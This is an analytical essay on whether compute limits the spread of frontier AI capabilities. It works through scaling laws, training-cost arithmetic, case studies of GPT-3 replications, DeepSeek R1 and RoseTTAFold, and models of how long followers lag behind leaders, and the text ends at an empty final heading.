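# Compute as a bottleneck on the spread of frontier AI capabilities, and what limiting access to it can do

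## What spreads, what it takes to build a frontier model, and what a bottleneck would mean

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and in the process picks up abilities such as writing software or answering exam questions. Developers make one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of text. Compute means the computing power this takes and the chips that supply it. The few companies that spend far more on compute than anyone else build the frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Other organisations then acquire similar capabilities, sometimes within months. Researchers use the term diffusion for this spread of models or of the means to make them. Its pace may depend on access to compute, or on knowledge such as algorithmic ideas, engineering skill and recipes for preparing data.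 Governments have a practical interest in which it is, because they can restrict the sale of chips far more easily than the movement of ideas.

As of December 2026, American companies make the leading models. The best models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed by an average of four months since January on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group. Leading developers keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

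People disagree about whether diffusion is good. Those who want to slow it worry about capabilities such as exploiting software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicts that such capabilities will appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then reach more and more actors, making coordination harder and accidents and misuse more likely. A delay would leave time to build defences. Those who want to encourage diffusion mainly cite cost. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says cheaper models handle many routine tasks well enough at as little as a fiftieth of the price. Outside researchers can also examine a model they can download. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial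 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) favours some controls on compute but lists the concentration of power among the risks of designing them badly.

### The routes by which capabilities spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models, uses "diffusion" to mean that an actor acquires some product of AI research, such as a trained model. A company can acquire a capability by copying the original model or by training its own to the same level. How much compute the company needs depends heavily on the route.

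| Route | How it works | Compute the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer posts the trained model, or the method and code, for anyone to download | Enough to run the model; a full training run if only the method is public |
| Replication | Another group trains a model of the same design from scratch, aiming to match the original | A full training run |
| Incremental research | Another group modifies a known method and gets a comparable or better model | A full training run and some experiments |
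| Independent discovery | Two groups reach the same idea separately, often from the same earlier work | A full training run and the experiments behind the idea |
| Paid interface | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to its answers | Almost none |
| Distillation | Another group trains its model on answers generated by a more capable one | A training run, possibly a much smaller one |
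| Theft | An intruder or insider copies the trained model | Enough to run the model |

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Publishing weights is irreversible. A paid interface lets customers use a model without having its weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account. In practice, developers also combine these routes. For example, a developer might start from published code, buy answers through a paid interface and distil them into its own model.

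Frontier AI developers now publish their methods less often. Pilz and colleagues recount that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of that information about GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas now spread more through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change companies.

A limit on training compute only restricts people who train models. It doesn't stop someone from downloading or stealing a finished one. Running a model also takes chips, however, so a thief with a few chips can run only a few copies, while the original developer may run a great many at once.

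### The inputs to a model, and how to count training compute

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to an AI system, data, algorithms and compute (the "AI triad"), and add the skilled people who use them. Unlike data and algorithms, compute is physical. Any number of developers can use the same algorithm at once, and a dataset costs little to copy, but two developers cannot both use a chip's full capacity at the same time. A seller can therefore deny chips to a particular buyer, and the supply chain for advanced chips depends on very few firms.

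The unit for counting training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. (Chip speed comes in FLOP per second.) A simple rule gives the total for a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, which adds four per parameter.

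OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports 3.14 × 10^23. The rule leaves out the attention operation, which typically adds less than a tenth to the total for models of that period. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those in use. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

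The compute cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP a chip actually performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate costs this way for recent Chinese models, assuming rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour and chips that achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in the main phase of training. With mid-range values of $2 and 25 per cent, training GPT-3 would take about 350,000 hours on a single Nvidia H800 chip and cost around $700,000. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the same run in 2020.

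### Why more compute gives a better model

Developers judge the basic training of a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token; lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

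L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. A bigger model and more text each reduce the loss, but by less and less each time, and enlarging one while the other stays fixed soon brings little improvement. The best way to use more compute is to increase both in about equal proportion, so that with four times the compute, the model is twice as large and trains on twice as much text.

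On Kaplan and colleagues' older fit, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided the developer splits the budget well. A developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would therefore have a loss about 12 per cent higher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls developers with around a tenth or less of the leading companies' compute "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) together. The 12 per cent figure is a poor guide to the difference in what the models can do. Pilz and colleagues point out that loss improves smoothly with compute, while particular abilities, such as three-digit addition, can appear over a narrow range of compute.

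The work of Hoffmann and colleagues also shows how knowledge can substitute for chips. Kaplan's group had advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann's group took the amount of compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and used it to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, and needed less compute to run. Any developer who read the paper could get the same gain without more compute.

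### Cheaper chips, better methods and effective compute

Reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper as hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency improve. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets from a given number of operations. Pilz and colleagues treat the first as converting money into operations and the second as converting operations into performance, so gains in the two multiply. In their example, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

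Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in frontier training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Higher spending explains most of the rest, with training costs growing 3.5 times a year.

Researchers combine the contributions of chips and methods in a measure called effective compute, which is raw training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference method. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, 10^25 FLOP of training with it counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. Nobody knows well how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, collects estimates for basic training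 that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, for all of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and a good part of that may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

The concept assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, a weakness that matters for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM and reports that the saving grows with the size of the run, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the frontier, developers with more chips benefit more from published ideas. But the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates the trend to 10^23, so the size of the effect for real frontier models is still a guess.

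### Reaching, following and leading

An input is a bottleneck for an actor when more of it would help the actor reach a goal and more of the other inputs would help little. Much of the disagreement about compute arises because people don't say which goal they mean. The goal may be to reach a capability that already exists, to follow the frontier at a steady distance, or to lead.

The compute needed to reach an existing capability falls over time. If it falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the original compute can reach the capability after one year without buying more chips, and an individual with a millionth can reach it after six, provided both learn the better methods as they appear. Across Epoch AI's interval, the developer's wait ranges from seven months to a little over three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence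 Research Institute (MIRI), measures this progress directly by recording the smallest training run to have reached each score on a capability index over time. It finds an average fall of sixtyfold per year, although that average depends on weights the analyst chose by judgement. At any of these rates, a shortage of compute delays those trying to reach an existing capability.

A follower's lag is the time between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. If a leader's raw compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve tenfold, its effective compute grows fiftyfold. A rival with the same methods and always a tenth of the chips then stays about seven months behind. The lag holds steady as long as the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's, and lengthens every year that it grows more slowly. A follower is therefore limited less by how many chips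 it has at any one date than by how fast it can add more. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This matches the calculated lag partly by luck, because the tenfold figures are only loosely known, and distillation may have shortened the real lag.

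No Chinese model led the index in that period. A leader has nobody to copy, so it has to find out by experiment which ideas work at a scale no one has tried. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The experiments cost more than the models that result. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 per cent of it went on the final training runs of released models. A follower should be able to skip much of the exploration and put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax did put in a larger share, 23 per cent of the $141 million it spent in a year, but Z.ai put in 12 per cent of its $216 million. These figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they are weak evidence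 about followers in general.

Even so, the difference in scale shows how a lack of compute can keep a company from reaching one goal but not another. MiniMax could train and release competitive products on its budget, but it could not have paid for a tenth of OpenAI's experiments. Restricting such a company's chips might keep it from ever leading, yet delay it by only some months in reaching last year's frontier capabilities. An organisation with plenty of chips may also fail to lead, because it has not had the right idea or lacks the engineers to make a very large training run work.

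## Case studies of models that others tried to match: GPT-3 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, so an organisation that wanted its own model of that quality had to train one. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a fellow at Rethink Priorities, investigated who had done this and what had held others back. Rethink Priorities published the study around the turn of 2023. It covers nine models, including GPT-3, took about 500 hours, and draws on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

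Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text token by token, uses all its parameters on every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, about a third as much as GPT-3. Seven of the nine models qualify. The other two were clearly weaker but interesting for other reasons. A copy counts as a replication only if its scores come within 2 per cent of the original's.

### Two years to a copy

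DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's announcement, but published nothing about it for another year. Meta released the first deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the announcement. It had as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 benchmarks, a gap that only just met Cottier's criterion.

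Copying GPT-3 was easier than the 23-month gap suggests. By Cottier's count, developers built nine other GPT-3-like models before OPT-175B, and most of those developers could probably have copied GPT-3. They changed the design or tried to improve on it instead, presumably because a company gains little from a model that only equals one its rival already sells. But none of them made their weights widely available, so most researchers had to wait almost two years, until Meta let them apply for OPT-175B's weights. BLOOM, from an open research collaboration called BigScience, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu AI, followed within a few months.

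Cottier is 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, working either alone or with a university or state body. Universities, very small companies, independent groups and government laboratories had produced none on their own. BLOOM and GLM-130B both fit this pattern. BigScience developed BLOOM with backing from the AI company Hugging Face and used a French public supercomputer, and Tsinghua worked with Zhipu AI on GLM-130B.

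### What the copy cost

Cottier estimated the compute cost and core team size for GPT-3 and for Meta's copy of it. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
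| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final training run fell about sevenfold in two years. Better chips could account for most of that, since the Nvidia A100s that Meta used are up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had. Meta gained little from better training methods because it was copying an old design. Cottier estimates that training a smaller model on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by another factor of three.

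The figures for 2020 are rough. Pilz and colleagues cite at least $4.6 million for the same run, which is below the low end of Cottier's interval. The $49 million total also depends on an allowance for experiments and failures that outsiders can only guess at.

Cottier estimates that for an average project of this kind, total compute cost 16 times as much as labour, with a very wide interval of three to 81 times. Compute also cost about 31 times as much as gathering the raw text. Cottier therefore concludes that access to compute was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was cheap and OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas.

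The cost comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because an organisation may be unable to get an input that makes up only a small part of its costs. Cottier's labour figure covers only salaries, not benefits or the cost of finding and attracting people who can train very large models. He also estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of billions of parameters. A university with a $6 million grant but nobody who had trained such models would have had a talent problem, even if wages were a small part of its budget.

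### Trading skill for money

Skill and money can partly replace each other, and Cottier tried to say how far. In symbols, the reasoning is roughly this:

total cost = F × p ÷ (u × s)

F is the number of FLOP in the final training run, and p is the price of one FLOP on a chip working at full speed. The variable u is the fraction of full speed that the team gets out of its chips, and s is the share of its total compute that goes into the final run rather than tests and failed attempts. Good engineers raise both u and s. A company with its own data centres pays a lower p than one that rents.

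Suppose an expert team runs its chips at half of full speed and uses half its compute for the final run, while a less experienced team runs its chips at 30 per cent of full speed and uses a fifth of its compute for the final run. The second team then needs about four times as much total compute to produce the same model, not counting any difference in the price of compute.

Cottier's own estimates give a similar ratio. Only the top three to seven AI companies had the people and hardware to copy GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million). With about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with two years of combined full-time experience on models of at least a billion parameters could have done it. The fivefold ratio is imprecise because the two ranges overlap.

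Still, the estimates suggest that even an excellent team, which could save most of a beginner's budget, would have needed a couple of million dollars. Published know-how saved less than skill did. Cottier estimates that disclosing all of a model's hyperparameters (settings such as its dimensions and how fast it learns) saves a copier about 8 per cent of the total compute cost, with an interval of 1 to 20 per cent.

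### DeepMind lacked the idea, EleutherAI lacked the chips

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the means to collect the data, so compute was not the obstacle for them. According to Cottier, they had not grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Once they learned this from GPT-3, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it, it would have taken another six months, with a range of one to 18, for anyone else to discover either.

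So only a drastic limit on chips would have slowed the two strongest followers much, though secrecy might have slowed them. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He also gave a 70 per cent chance that the leading developers would publish less in future, as OpenAI then did with GPT-4. But the most important thing Google and DeepMind learned from GPT-3 was that it worked, and a company can hardly hide that while selling access to the model.

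EleutherAI, by contrast, had the idea behind GPT-3 from the start but lacked the hardware. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on the group's history, it began in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3, and its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. OpenAI had published GPT-3's settings. When it announced its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI (2022) described months of shipping delays during the global chip shortage. It trained the model on chips that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, provided for free.

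GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 15 per cent of GPT-3's training compute and below Cottier's threshold. It averaged 49 per cent on seven language tasks, against 54 per cent for the largest GPT-3 model. A software bug lowered some of GPT-NeoX-20B's scores, so the true gap was probably smaller.

Gaps in public knowledge also delayed the project, but only by months. Cottier estimates that a lack of open-source training code added two months to EleutherAI's project and a lack of ready-made data added another four weeks, while copying GPT-3's published settings saved one month. Meta, which had more engineers, lost only about two weeks because it lacked the code.

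EleutherAI may, however, have been able to find the compute for a full-size model and chosen to stop, and its later history gives this some support. In a retrospective, the group says a "prolonged lull" followed the release in February 2022, mainly because several leaders left for other employers and those who stayed were busy with projects elsewhere. It was hard to keep unpaid volunteers whose skills could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. By the end of 2022 other organisations had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI's members felt free to do the research they had wanted such models for.

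The chip shortage explains why GPT-NeoX-20B was late, and probably why it was small, but not why it had no larger successor. Cottier correctly counts EleutherAI's effort as a replication attempt that had not succeeded, but from mid-2022 the group had much less reason to try.

### The organisations that never tried

EleutherAI left a record of its attempt, but most organisations that might have wanted their own GPT-3 never started, and case studies can't show why. A government laboratory, for example, may have lacked the money, the engineers or any interest in a chatbot. The sample is self-selected, because its companies already believed they could pay for the training and would benefit from it. The companies that succeeded were all well funded, but this doesn't prove that a lack of money stopped the rest. The sample would also miss any secret project.

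The 10^23 FLOP criterion has a similar problem. It defines the models by how much compute they used, so it was bound to select developers with a lot of compute and would have excluded a group that matched GPT-3 with far less. This probably made little difference in 2022, since even the improved training method of Hoffmann and colleagues needed about 10^23 FLOP to match GPT-3. As methods improve, the same criterion would miss more and more of the relevant models.

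Cottier acknowledges much of this, warning that many estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, that the study generalises from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

I find the gifts of compute more persuasive than the cost shares.

EleutherAI and BigScience already had the idea and many of the skills, and they produced large models after CoreWeave gave chips to EleutherAI and BigScience got time on a French supercomputer. More compute helped them directly, as one would expect if compute was their bottleneck. Cottier ranks such sponsorship second among the things that sped up diffusion, behind publicity about GPT-3's abilities and ahead of open-source training tools. But sponsors tend to pick groups that look likely to succeed, so these cases don't show that chips alone would have been enough for other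 groups.

Cottier concludes that compute is the best input to restrict for anyone who wants to slow diffusion, provided that training is very expensive and developers keep the weights private. Compute limited the spread of GPT-3-like models because both conditions held. Once Meta shared OPT-175B, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources to run such a model, since running one costs far less than developing it. If training becomes cheap while the best models stay closed, Cottier expects information security and secrecy about methods to matter more than they did in 2022.

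### The first reasoning models

GPT-3 improved on its predecessor mainly through scale, but the next advance that rivals rushed to match came from a new way of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI made it by further training a conventional language model to reason this way without going wrong. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* points out that users saw only o1's final answer and a brief summary of the steps, so rivals could not learn how it reasoned just by reading its output.

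Several developers still caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The followers were probably a little slower than these intervals suggest, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, attracted the most attention of any follower. It released R1 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, and let anyone download the weights. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. For the o1 estimate, Epoch assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning was comparatively small. R1 came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks and, if both estimates are right, took a tenth of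 the training compute.

Ordinary progress in methods explains part of that tenfold difference. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the conventional model that R1 is based on, in December. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, seven months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of almost four. DeepSeek's own engineering, its use of other companies' models and errors in the estimates could each account for some of the rest.

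The four months are also a flattering measure of DeepSeek's speed. V3 was nearly finished or already in training when o1 appeared,

 or at the least well into preparation, so the interval mostly measures how long DeepSeek took to add reasoning to a strong model it was building anyway. An organisation without such a model would have needed much longer.

### What DeepSeek's published cost left out

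R1 gained a reputation for having cost almost nothing. In a 2025 *Nature* article, DeepSeek put the training cost at $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips (reported in OODA Loop's *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train*). At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on all 512 chips. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, around 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

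Training V3 accounts for essentially all of the other 97 per cent. On the same assumptions, the full 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $9 million, roughly 30 times the published figure. Across Denain and Wu's range of rents and chip speeds, the cost is roughly $5 million to $22 million.

Even that figure excludes the cost of the experiments that led to the successful training runs. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research and development compute as Epoch AI found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai (10 to 23 per cent), DeepSeek would have spent roughly $40 million to $90 million in total on research and development compute for these models. This estimate is rough at best, because the shares cover all of a company's research over a period and DeepSeek was not one of the three companies.

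When R1 came out, some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its training cost, but Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* judged this implausible. A developer trying to match the model can still learn very little from an accurate price for the last stage of training about the budget needed to train a similar one from scratch.

R1 is therefore a poor example of catching up without much compute. DeepSeek used about 13 times as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It had less compute than OpenAI but far more than any university group in Cottier's study, and it was well funded, like the companies that had matched GPT-3. R1 does show that a large disadvantage in compute need not delay a follower for long when the advance is a method that the follower can add to a model it already has. Knowing that the method worked helped a great deal, as it had helped Google and DeepMind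 in 2020. Others could then build on R1 with even less compute by distilling it into smaller models.

### AlphaFold 2, where compute was cheap

A university team can quickly build a program similar to a leading one when training takes little compute, as a case from biology shows. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold's training compute was less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's. At the price per FLOP implied by the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3, training RoseTTAFold would have cost about $20,000.

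The academics knew the general outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training techniques. Their model, RoseTTAFold, came close to AlphaFold 2 without matching it. On a measure of how well predicted shapes agree with the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. RoseTTAFold used half the compute, which may explain some of the gap, though nobody has worked out how much. But a team that could afford one such run could probably have afforded two, so the missing design details were likely the greater handicap. DeepMind published those details in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

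## Mathematical models of who gains as compute gets cheaper

Cheap training let an academic team follow AlphaFold 2 within months, and training to any fixed standard gets cheaper every year. This helps small developers reach the level large developers have already achieved, but large developers buy the same cheaper chips and read the same papers, so they advance in the meantime. Simple mathematical models can show which effect is larger, and the answer depends heavily on what one measures.

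### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues combine hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency in one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Both functions improve over time. If each improvement helps by the same proportion at every scale, the model reduces to a multiplication:

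effective compute = I × H × A

I is the money spent on training, H the operations a dollar buys, and A the algorithmic efficiency. Performance rises with the product.

Reaching a fixed level of performance takes a fixed amount of effective compute, E, so it costs E ÷ (H × A). That cost falls every year, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount gets more effective compute every year and trains better models, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues made the same argument about data.

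The cost of training their image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Chip operations per dollar doubled about every two years, a fourfold gain over the period. Better methods halved the operations needed every nine months, a gain of about 40-fold. Multiplied together, these gains predict a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual 200-fold fall. A developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could have bought about 200 times as much effective compute as in 2017, but would have had little use for most of it because accuracy on this task can't exceed 100 per cent.

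The model also gives the length of a follower's wait. If a follower spends R times less than the leader and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor g each year, then

wait in years = log R ÷ log g

If training costs fall 4.2-fold a year and a leader reaches some capability with a $1 billion training run, a company with $10 million can reach it 3.2 years later, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can reach it after eight years. By then the leader has a better model. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period".

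These waits stay the same for every new capability only because the model holds everyone's spending constant. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others, and falling costs may be part of the reason. Epoch AI argues that a method that still works at the largest scale makes very large training runs more worthwhile, so companies spend more. Epoch AI puts the design changes in DeepSeek's V3 in this category. Distillation, by contrast, produces mostly an access effect, because it helps others reach an existing level of capability but does little to raise the highest level.

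Pilz and colleagues also describe a case in which leaders lose their advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute barely improves a leader's program, and everyone else catches up.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that language models in general have a ceiling of this kind, because their loss can't fall below a certain minimum. The paper compares a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on each training run, with a frontier developer, who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget every year. Both get the same chips and methods.

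Loss in their model follows a fit of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues made:

L = L₀ + K × C^−α

C is effective compute, L₀ is the floor, and K and α are fitted constants, with α about 0.155. Compute can only reduce the part above the floor. After t years the difference in loss between the two developers is

gap = K × C₀^−α × [(g_a × g_h)^−αt − (g_a × g_h × g_i)^−αt]

C₀ is the effective compute both start with. The three growth factors are annual: g_a for algorithms, g_h for hardware and g_i for the frontier developer's investment. At the start the terms in the square brackets are equal and there is no gap. The frontier developer's term then shrinks faster, which opens one. But both terms are heading for zero, so the difference between them has to head there too. The gap is widest at

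t = ln[ln(g_a × g_h × g_i) ÷ ln(g_a × g_h)] ÷ (α × ln g_i)

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so it does not affect when the gap peaks, though it does affect the gap's size. With the growth factors in the paper (2.8 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 3.57 for investment), the peak comes after a little over three years. The timing depends much more on the exponent, and with the older value of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about ten years.

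A small gap in loss may still be a large gap in what people care about. Gundlach and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and the gap in scores also opens and then closes. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, the frontier developer's lead lasts longer.

They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. At their growth rates, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 after 20 years of convergence, which is still less than a page of ordinary text. A human reader would need far more.

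Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models sold at a fixed price of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best at any price. But these are prices for using a model, not for training one. When they compared models of a fixed size, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or even growing, though they call that result inconclusive.

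Lynch nevertheless concluded for MIT Sloan: "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." The formula for loss does not support this conclusion on its own, as a worked example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold for everyone, and the exponent α is 0.15. The frontier developer and the follower start at the same level, but the frontier developer triples its investment every year while the follower's budget stays fixed. The follower's effective compute then grows 4.2-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 12.6-fold.

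These rates are plausible round numbers. The hardware and investment rates are a little below Epoch AI's figures for growth in chip performance per dollar and frontier training costs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of using open models to estimate that algorithmic progress is about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies similar factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms) and rounds the product down to tenfold.

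| Years since the start | Frontier's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's | Gap in loss, as % of the starting loss above the floor | Years until the follower reaches the frontier's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 9 | 7.7 |

The gap in loss peaks at 21 per cent after about three and a half years and then shrinks, but the ratio of effective compute keeps tripling every year. The follower's lag grows without limit, by about 0.77 years for each year at the frontier.

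When loss is plotted against effective compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve falls and gradually flattens towards the floor. The frontier developer's lead in compute grows threefold each year, but the two developers' losses end up close together because both reach the flat part of the curve. The follower's lag in years depends on the compute gap. After t years the follower has a factor of 3^t to make up and gains 4.2-fold a year, so it needs t × ln 3 ÷ ln 4.2 years, or 0.77t. In year ten the follower still has 12 per cent of its original loss above the floor and the frontier developer has 2 per cent. Because the curve is so flat, the follower takes almost eight years to close even this small gap.

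The timing depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, the gap in loss peaks after about two years and the lag grows by 0.42 years per year. At twofold a year, the low end of Epoch's range, the gap peaks after 4.4 years and the lag grows by 1.07 years per year.

The later rows also assume that investment keeps tripling, which it can't do for long. Starting from Anthropic's recent spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter, five more years of tripling would bring spending to nearly $10 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all current AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If the frontier developer's budget stopped growing after year five, the follower's lag would stay at 3.8 years, but the gap in loss would keep shrinking.

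The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what limiting a follower's compute would do. A one-time cut of the follower's fixed budget to a tenth of its value would delay its arrival at every level by 1.6 years, and this extra delay would never grow. Restricting the budget's growth would add more delay each year. If a follower that could double its investment every year had its budget frozen instead, its lag would grow by 0.77 years per year rather than 0.19.

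### Meek and mighty metrics

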